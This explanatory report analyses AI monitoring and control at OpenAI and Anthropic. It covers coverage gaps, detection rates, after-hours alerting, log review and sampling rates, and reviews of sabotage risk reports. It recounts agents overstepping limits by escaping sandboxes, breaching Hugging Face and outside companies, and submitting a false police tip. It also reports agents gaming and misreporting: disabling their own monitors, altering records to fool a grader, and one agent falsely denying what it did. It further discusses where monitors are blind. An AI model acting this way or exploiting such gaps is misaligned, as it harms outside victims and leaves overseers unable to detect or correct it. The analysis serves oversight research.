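The difference between 99.9% and 90% coverage therefore matters much more than the simple product suggests. With a 0.1% gap, the system still stops most harmful actions even if they are a hundred times as common in the gap as elsewhere. With a 10% gap, the monitor never sees more than half of them if they are ten times as common there. But even a monitor with 99.9% coverage stops nothing if an agent does all its damage in the remaining 0.1%.

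A scheming agent would have reason to look for unmonitored activity, but harm can be concentrated there even without scheming. Staff may leave an experiment unmonitored because it is new or unusual, and a model is also more likely to do something nobody planned for in such work. A company may also leave a setting unmonitored because it has misjudged the risk.

OpenAI seems to have misjudged which of its work was riskiest in 2026. In August, it wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its highest-risk work. But the attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running, according to Diario TI. Those evaluations were probably outside the March figure, which covered coding agents, so OpenAI could have reported 100%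 coverage on that measure without being any more likely to catch the attack.

Putting monitors on the riskiest work first is still sensible. If harmful actions were a tenth as common in the unmonitored activity as in the monitored activity, a system with 90% coverage would stop about 71% of them, almost as many as one with 99.9% coverage. A company with limited computing power might do better by monitoring its most powerful agents closely than by applying a weaker check to everything. But outsiders can't tell from a single percentage whether a company has left out its safest work or its most dangerous. They would need to know what the unmonitored agents were doing and what they had access to.

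The calculation may also be too pessimistic about harm that takes several steps. Suppose an agent needs three harmful actions to succeed, and the monitoring system has a 72% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three actions get through is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2%. But they are probably not independent. A monitor that misses the first action may miss the other two for the same reason, and if the agent is working in an unmonitored setup, none of the three will be reviewed.

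### What OpenAI has said about detection

The 80% in the example is invented because OpenAI has not published a detection rate for its internal traffic. In March, it said it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real work. To measure this, OpenAI would need to know about the missed cases, and it usually has no other record of them.

Employee reports gave OpenAI one independent check on its monitor. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as suspicious, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they notice, and misbehaviour that is obvious to a busy engineer is probably easier for a monitor to spot too. Tarre also reports that the latest monitor had a perfect score in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the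 test was in several ways easier than real deployment.

By October, OpenAI was testing its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, according to Diario TI. These tests are closer to what a control evaluation needs, though OpenAI's October account gave no detection rates. In December, OpenAI added that monitoring results depend on the workloads models encounter as well as on the failures its monitors can detect, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. A month with no detected failures could mean that the models behaved well, that they had few opportunities to behave badly, or that the monitors missed something.

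Publishing a detection rate would do harm if a hostile model could learn from it which attacks were likely to succeed. A single rate from a red-team exercise, published without the attacks, would reveal little about that. Outsiders could also use it to replace the made-up 80% with a measured figure, although it would apply only to attacks resembling those the red team tried.

### Alerts that wait for working hours

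The October account is more informative about response. The highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. This is much better than the March system, which reviewed a session only after it had ended. If an agent worked for a day without stopping, a review 30 minutes after the session ended could come more than 24 hours after a harmful action.

OpenAI sends people alerts at all hours only for frontier training. For other traffic, which makes up most of what it monitors, it sends alerts during working hours. The exception is internal Codex traffic, for which OpenAI has turned off live alerts to people even though its stated coverage is full.

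Limited staffing hours can reduce the benefit of monitoring far more than a coverage gap does. Suppose agents work evenly around the clock, every harmful action needs an answer within minutes, and staff receive alerts only 40 hours a week. Even if they answer every alert they receive, they can deal with at most 40/168, or 24%, of the detected actions. With 99.9% coverage and an 80% detection rate, they would stop about 19% of all harmful actions.

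The real figure is probably higher. Staff start much of the agents' work during the day, and they can deal with some kinds of harm, such as a flaw inserted into code, the next morning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI also requires a separate automatic reviewer for all internal Codex use, which can block some actions. But as agents work for longer without supervision, more of what they do will happen when no staff are at work.

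OpenAI limits alerts because there are too many false alarms. Tens of millions of trajectories in five months is roughly a million or more a week. If a monitor wrongly raised a top-priority alert for one in 10,000 trajectories, staff would get about 100 false alarms a week, or 14 a day. People who are woken that often soon stop taking alerts seriously. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also lower the detection rate. A better monitor would ease this trade-off, which is one reason progress in monitoring techniques matters even when a company is willing to use them.

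OpenAI was also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would make the response depend less on who is awake. Half an hour may still be too long for an attack that runs at machine speed, and each false alarm that nobody dismisses would interrupt legitimate work. If the safeguard mistakenly stops valuable research and OpenAI still keeps it, that would be decent evidence that OpenAI is willing to accept disruption to its work for the sake of control.

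### A safety case for each kind of workload

In October, OpenAI also announced a plan under which each category of workload would need its own safety case for monitoring, and any workload that failed to meet this requirement would shut down automatically. Help Net Security reports that the plan followed cases in which agents remained under review themselves but launched new workloads that were not monitored. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforced its monitoring requirements.

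The plan goes further than OpenAI's September guidelines, which covered only reinforcement learning. A safety case for other workloads could still borrow elements of those guidelines. The Indian Express reports that they include live monitoring with a high detection rate, alerts that reach someone on call, and an automatic pause before a run leads to harm.

The main weakness of a company-wide coverage figure is that millions of well-monitored coding sessions can offset an unmonitored set of evaluations. A separate safety case for each category would address this, because the evaluations would have to meet the standard by themselves. Each safety case should also reflect what the agents can do. An agent that drafts documents in a closed environment might need only occasional review, while one that can change the monitoring code should need nearly complete coverage and an immediate response.

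For the safety case to be more than a form to fill in, it would have to include:

- the share of activity in the category that the monitors actually review, checked against an independent record of what the agents did;
- the detection rate against a red team that knows how the system works;
- the time it takes to respond at night and at weekends, as well as during the day;
- what happens to the workload if its monitor fails or falls behind.

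OpenAI has already described measures that relate to several of these points, but a plan announced in October does not show that any workload has met such a standard. The evidence would be completed safety cases and examples of workloads that OpenAI stopped because their safety cases were inadequate. If every category passed on the first attempt, outsiders would have reason to wonder how demanding the standard was.

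How OpenAI draws the categories also matters. "Internal evaluations" could include both a harmless arithmetic test and an exercise in which a model practises breaking into computers. A safety case based on the average evaluation would put the dangerous ones back where they were in July. Narrower categories avoid this, but they require people to write and check more safety cases.

Every coverage figure is a share of known activity, so it leaves out workloads that nobody has categorized. A rogue deployment of the kind Phuong describes would appear in neither the monitored total nor the unmonitored one. Automatic termination could help, depending on how OpenAI builds it. If its computers run only workloads that have an approved safety case and a working monitor, they should also stop a copy of a model that an agent has started by itself, but that copy would keep running if they check only the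 workloads on a list.

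## The Hugging Face attack and later incidents: what caught and missed attempts show

Three sets of incidents at OpenAI between July and October 2026 show how its monitors and staff performed when models got around their restrictions. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In September, a model reached the internet during training, and OpenAI's monitors flagged it within minutes. In October, agents weakened the monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work.

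### July: the victim spoke first

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, looked for the test's answers online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

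OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on this evaluation, but the company had other warnings, some of them weeks before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages |
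| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage in an internal service that the agents were using | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking on its own data |
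| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the evaluation, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were passing messages through an internal service, but the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The missing monitors explain only part of the failure, because on at least one occasion OpenAI detected the problem and responded inadequately.

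OpenAI also discovered its role in the attack indirectly. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which the company says did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it.

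Fast alerts are of limited use if a company doesn't know everywhere a model is running. OpenAI took longer to shut everything down than to stop the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that had been little used.

Outside reviewers examined only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look at the events of 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June came before that period, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

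### September: a quick alert and a slow stop

On 20 September, a model in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool found too little, so it got onto the live internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitors, which were running this time, flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This happened on a Sunday, but OpenAI alerts staff at any hour only for frontier training, so the run was covered.

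Stopping the model took much longer. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report on the incident, the model got its first outside answer at 09:50, the alert went out at 10:02, and a reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05. The model kept working until 12:34, almost two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the reported times are right, staff missed that deadline by about two hours. The model did little harm in that time. It sent the chatbot 18 more questions, failed to identify the author and told the user so. A model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server could have done far more harm in the same time.

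The quick alert may also have been better than OpenAI's usual performance. When the company searched its older records, it found similar attempts, some of which its safeguards had failed to detect properly. OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after the September escape while it strengthened the barriers.

### October: agents that weakened the monitoring

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates the next two cases to 3 and 6 October. In the first, a staff member told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages on Slack while it built a set of tests. The agent applied this instruction to safety alerts as well and blocked them, so the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody received them.

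In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that neither case led to a break-in at an outside service and both models were already available to the public. Help Net Security reports that neither run stopped automatically and neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately. Those ratings may make sense as measures of the immediate harm each agent did, but they would understate the danger, because disabling a monitor also makes later harm harder to notice.

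News accounts of these cases leave out who first noticed the problem and how long that took, so it's hard to compare OpenAI's speed with its speed in September. In the second case, the user's question suggests that a person may have been suspicious, but it could also have been a routine check at the end of the job.

OpenAI responded by specifically instructing the automatic reviewer, which it requires for internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures, but these cases showed that the general instruction was not enough.

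### OpenAI's replay of the July attack

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In October, it reported that its newer monitors, tested on a replay of the recorded activity, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. The company believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services.

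OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew well, and Diario TI (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the test. OpenAI says that when it reviewed its old records after the attack, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. This is a sensible way to learn from an incident, but, as with the replayed sessions of the withdrawn model, a good result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The September alert is better evidence because it came during a real escape that OpenAI had not planned.

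The replay also leaves out the earliest opportunities to intervene. Its stated times only make sense if they are counted from July, but agents had first reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment in late May. An alert then might have done more good than one in July. The research model behind the attack was still in training while agents had unintended internet access and a way to pass messages, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Stopping the run in May might have kept the model from learning it.

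A replay can test whether an alert would have gone out, but not what staff would have done next. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff had an alert and a broadly correct explanation, but they let the run continue. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and when they should, and staff would probably react differently today. The September escape offers some support for this because a person looked at the alert almost immediately, but the model still kept working for hours.

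Unannounced exercises would be a more convincing test. A red team could stage an escape that neither the monitors' designers nor the staff on call had seen before, and the company could measure and publish how long it took to stop the escape.

### Two readings of a caught attempt

A caught attempt can be evidence that safeguards work. In the September case, for example, the monitors found a real escape and a person saw the alert within minutes. Redwood's argument that a caught attempt is a win for safety also applies to this case.

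The same attempt is also evidence that models now try to get around their restrictions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes this more seriously in a post on the long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff, published in his newsletter thezvi. He welcomed the withdrawal but argued that a company that keeps patching each new problem is sitting on a time bomb. The patches may stop the failures already seen, but the next model may find a different way through.

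Both readings can be true, and the number of catches cannot show which matters more. The following figures are invented.

| Attempts | Detection rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |

The company reports 50 catches in each of the first two rows. If it went from the first row one year to the second row the next, its report would look unchanged even though the number of missed attempts had tripled. A rise in catches is just as ambiguous. Catches could go from 50 to 100 because models try twice as often, which leaves more attempts uncaught, or from 50 to 80 because the monitor has improved, which leaves fewer.

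Changes in coverage make the count even harder to interpret. OpenAI monitored far more of its models' activity in the autumn than in early summer, so it would probably have caught more attempts even if its models had behaved as before. The September and October incidents therefore don't show that its models' behavior was getting worse.

Applying the same monitor to records from different times is one way to separate the two explanations. OpenAI did something close to this after the July attack, when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. Agents probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If the review detected these behaviours equally well throughout the run, the increases reflect a real change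 in the model.

That assumption may not hold when a company compares different models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI says advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. The same monitor reading this reasoning could therefore catch a smaller share of a newer model's attempts. The company might then see a steady number of catches and conclude that its models were behaving no worse, when it had moved from the first row of the table to the second.

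### Estimating the attempts nobody caught

If a company has two separate ways of finding bad behaviour, it can use the overlap between what they find to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same approach to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one check finds 40 attempts, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second check found 20 of the 40 attempts on the first list, which suggests that it finds about half of all attempts. If its 30 finds are half of the total, the total is 60:

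estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the checks found 40 + 30 − 20, or 50 different attempts. The estimate therefore suggests that about 10 got past both.

This works only if an attempt found by one check is no more likely than any other attempt to be found by the other. The two checks will often share blind spots. For example, both may easily find an agent that writes openly about breaking a rule but miss one that doesn't. If there were another 40 attempts that neither check could detect, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the formula would still give 60 even though the true total would be 100.

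The estimate can also be too high if the checks tend to find different kinds of behaviour, because few attempts will then appear on both lists. When the numbers are small, chance can also change the estimate considerably. It would be 80 if the two lists shared 15 attempts, and 48 if they shared 25.

The method can be misleading when the checks have similar blind spots, as OpenAI's employee reports show. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so the formula would imply that it missed nothing, which OpenAI itself did not claim.

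A better pair of checks would use different evidence. One might read an agent's reasoning and actions while the other searched network records for connections that should not exist, which could expose an agent that left its intentions out of its reasoning. Both checks would need to examine the same activity independently. If the network check covered only cases the first monitor had flagged, every case it found would already be on the first list, and the formula would again give an estimate of zero cases missed by the first monitor.

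OpenAI's layered system already collects some data that could help estimate how much harmful activity its first check misses. Diario TI reports that this check passes suspicious activity to a second one, along with a random 5% of the activity it did not flag. If the second check found three harmful cases in that sample, the first had probably missed about 60, since the sample covers one-twentieth of the unflagged activity. Three cases would give only a rough estimate, and it would leave out any harmful activity the second check couldn't recognise.

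Outsiders can provide another check, at least when agents act outside the company. They found the July attack first. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) reports another case, in which OpenAI's agents wrote some 18,000 posts on an old German programming wiki between May and June. OpenAI knew about the posts but did not disclose them until others had found out. The number of public incidents is therefore lower than the number the company has caught, which is lower than the number that occurred.

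### What these incidents say about a scheming model

None of these incidents clearly involved scheming. In July, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. If the agents had hidden aims of their own, there would be little reason for so much of their activity to come from tasks they couldn't solve. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

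OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software setup from its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This fits the view that the July behaviour depended heavily on the task and its setting. It is weaker evidence against scheming, because a scheming model might also behave better if it believed it was in normal use.

Some of the behaviour is harder to attribute to overzealousness. In July, agents sometimes tried to alter or erase records to hide their cheating from the automated grader. They described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might be useful to the group. In the October Astra case, the agent hid what it had done from the user by falsely denying it. Scheming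 involves such concealment, but it also requires an aim of the agent's own, and there is no good evidence that this agent had one. Transformer, citing Reuters, reports that an internally deployed OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how agents could escape the company's constraints. Such notes are worrying whatever led the model to write them, because a later model with worse aims could use them.

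The attempts that got through are better evidence of how control would work against a scheming model than the attempts OpenAI caught. If an agent can break through a barrier while looking for test answers, an equally capable agent that wanted to escape could probably break through it too. Staff let the June run continue for reasons unrelated to the agents' motives, so they could also make that mistake with a scheming model.

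Success against a careless agent carries over much less well to a scheming model, which would have reason to act rarely and choose its moment. The July agents were very conspicuous, and their activity even caused an outage. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. An agent that tries 20 times has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8²⁰), while one that tries only once has a 20% chance. A weak monitor can therefore look very good if the agents it has faced so far were persistent and made no effort to hide.

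The harm could also be much less visible than a break-in. Transformer describes a model that slightly alters experimental results or steers researchers towards dead ends. Hugging Face reported the attack, but nobody outside the company would be there to report this kind of harm, and staff might mistake the result for an ordinary failed experiment.

The October cases come closest to the situation that control is meant to handle, because agents disabled the monitoring. They also show a problem with relying on one AI agent to restrain another. In the Sol case, an agent working under another warned against silencing the alerts, then silenced them when ordered to.

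OpenAI has not decided whether the two October agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it. To find out, it plans to compare their behaviour in paired tests, rerun them many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. It would be informative to compare how often agents remove a monitor with how often they remove another component they had been told to keep. If they dropped both equally often, they would probably be careless with instructions. If they kept removing only the monitor, even after staff had explained why it mattered, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

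## Anthropic's search of its agent logs

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checked whether its own tests had gone wrong in a similar way. It began reviewing stored transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so they might never have found out without the logs.

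In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

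### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, but it missed a fourth incident. Anthropic (2026) explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

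In one of the missed runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own exercise impossible to complete and tried eight times to give up, but another misconfiguration kept the session going. The model then found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic had a record of this attack but left it out of the search. A large number of reviewed transcripts can therefore be misleading in the same way as a high coverage figure.

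The second, much wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents (agents that other agents start to do part of a task) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

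The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to establish how reliable it was. A search with an independent 80% chance of catching each serious incident would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one with a 50% chance would do so about 6% of the time. The known incidents also had a lot in common, since they all came from one partner's exercises, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the search. A harder test would be to plant several kinds of staged incidents in the archive without telling the search's designers what they look like.

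The search also covered only signs of internet access. These were sensible to look for after a series of break-ins, but they would not reveal an agent that quietly spoiled an experiment inside the company.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

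The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, nine days later, and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

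Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the tip. The search may not have covered that transcript, or may have classified it as minor. ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) helps explain the timing. Anthropic first concentrated on cyber evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later widened its review to tests that use real websites.

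The wider review found other cases, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories, including using a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers all of them much less severe than the earlier break-ins, which seems fair. But the September result meant only that the search had found nothing else as bad as a break-in, and a reader could easily have thought it had found nothing else at all.

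### What makes a log useful

A log helps with control only if it exists and is complete, the agent can't alter it, and someone reads it in time. Anthropic's experience gives some evidence on each of these conditions.

The first is the best supported. Anthropic still had the January transcript in August, roughly seven months later. If it had deleted transcripts after three months, the fourth incident would probably have stayed unknown.

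Anthropic could also investigate why the models had acted as they did, because it had kept full transcripts rather than only a list of break-ins. Researchers restarted models from points in the recorded sessions and changed the evidence the models saw. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a notice from the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real.

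Logs can be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the recording of flagged traffic. The raw transcripts survived, but anyone checking the flagged cases would have found none from those chats. These were contractor chats rather than agent sessions, but the same fault in a company's agent monitoring would be serious, because staff could easily take an empty list of alerts to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

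Investigators rely on the log, so it matters that the agent cannot alter it. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified some records. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, which is reassuring if the transcripts are intact. Network records would be a good independent check on this, provided the agent cannot access them.

An agent writes part of its own log, so the log can contain false statements even if it is protected from changes. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account, and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the systems were part of the exercise. An automated monitor can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, when tested on the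 Mythos 5 transcript, accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated, and so would probably have missed the incident.

Anthropic's logs did worst on being read in time.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | Roughly seven months |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
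| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

OpenAI's monitors, by comparison, flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. Anthropic's delays were long enough that a model could finish whatever it was doing and anyone harmed could go months without knowing.

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its automated monitoring would probably reveal widespread misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company had failed to notice real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He overstates the scale by writing that all 141,006 runs had open internet access, when Anthropic's figure counts runs that could have had it. His main point stands, because the transcripts were available for months and Anthropic learned of the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure.

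### How little a 0.2% sample catches

Anthropic's review practices make the delays less surprising. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Diario TI's summary of the August risk report gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for some traffic, including the traffic that contained the cybersecurity incidents.

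At that rate, each transcript has a 99.8% chance of going unreviewed. If there are *k* harmful events, each in a different transcript, and the company picks transcripts independently and at random, the chance that it reviews at least one of them is:

chance of reviewing at least one = 1 − 0.998ᵏ

| Harmful events | Chance of reviewing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
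| 347 | 50% |
| About 1,500 | 95% |

The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run had had a 0.2% chance of being sampled for review, Anthropic would have had about a 1.4% chance of reviewing at least one of them.

The formula may understate the chance of catching a harmful event if the company samples individual actions instead of whole transcripts. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so each contained many actions that a reviewer might have come across, though a single action can look harmless out of context. In other respects the formula overstates the chance, because it assumes that a reviewer recognises every harmful event. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, the chance of catching at least one out of 100 falls from 18% to about 15%. Several harmful actions in one transcript also count only once, since the company reviews either all of them or none.

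Small random samples are good for measuring common problems. If 1% of sessions contain minor misbehaviour, a sample of 10,000 sessions will include about 100 examples, which is enough for a decent estimate. Control is mainly about rare and serious actions, which a sample of that size would usually miss.

A higher sampling rate helps, but running a simple check on all activity first may help more. OpenAI's 5% sample would include at least one of 10 harmful events about 40% of the time, and it covers only activity that has already passed a first check. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for a simple warning sign, which left a number that Claude could review. It found the gap in August and published the result within about six weeks of the start of that month, so cost alone is not a convincing reason to leave almost all of an archive unread. This approach requires knowing what warning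 sign to look for, and subtle sabotage may not have one.

Anthropic has since expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and built a live monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. After the October review, it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new detection tools blocked all the October cases in tests. Those tests, like OpenAI's replay of the July attack, used incidents the company already knew about.

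### Figures that would make logs better evidence

A company that keeps logs has some record to investigate once it suspects a problem. To judge whether those logs would help the company stop a hostile model, outsiders would need figures on how long it keeps them, whether they are intact and how it reviews them.

A retention figure would cover how long the company keeps full transcripts for each kind of work and what share of sessions has one. The company could check that share by comparing its transcripts with a separate record, such as a list of the computing jobs it ran. This would reveal sessions without transcripts, including any that an agent had started without permission.

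To test the integrity of its logs, the company could give a red team the same access as its agents and ask the team to change or delete records. It could then publish how often the team succeeded and how often anyone noticed, without revealing the methods. Merely stating that the logs are tamper-proof would be much weaker evidence, just as OpenAI's claim to have fixed its vulnerabilities was weaker evidence than a second test.

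Review figures should include the share of transcripts reviewed in each category, the detection rate on planted incidents, and the time between a harmful action and its discovery. They should also list the longest delays separately, because an average could hide them. If a company found 99 incidents within an hour and one after 72 days, the average delay would be about 18 hours and the median no more than an hour.

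METR may be able to check some of this, because Anthropic has agreed to give it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic could also repeat its full search every few months and report how many serious cases it found that its live monitors had missed.

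## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews: control arguments in a safety case

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it rates the danger from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. The reasons for each rating matter for AI control, because a company can run monitors and describe them at length but still judge the risk low for another reason, such as the model being too weak to do serious damage.

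### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic (2025) wrote its first such report as a pilot, mainly about Claude Opus 4. It defined sabotage as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, poison training data, or distort decisions inside a major government.

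METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three general claims behind the rating:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. This is an inability argument.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. This is also an inability argument, but control depends on it, because monitors can more easily catch a model that is bad at hiding.
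- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next. This is an alignment argument.

Anthropic then judged what reduced the risk along each of the nine routes, and its evidence included the safeguards it had in place.

METR saw much more than the public did. From 20 August 2025 it had an unredacted draft, a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and evidence of how the company checked its monitors' accuracy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out instead of giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone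 who read only the finished report could not have found that mistake.

METR's access was also limited. It managed to interview only one employee, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

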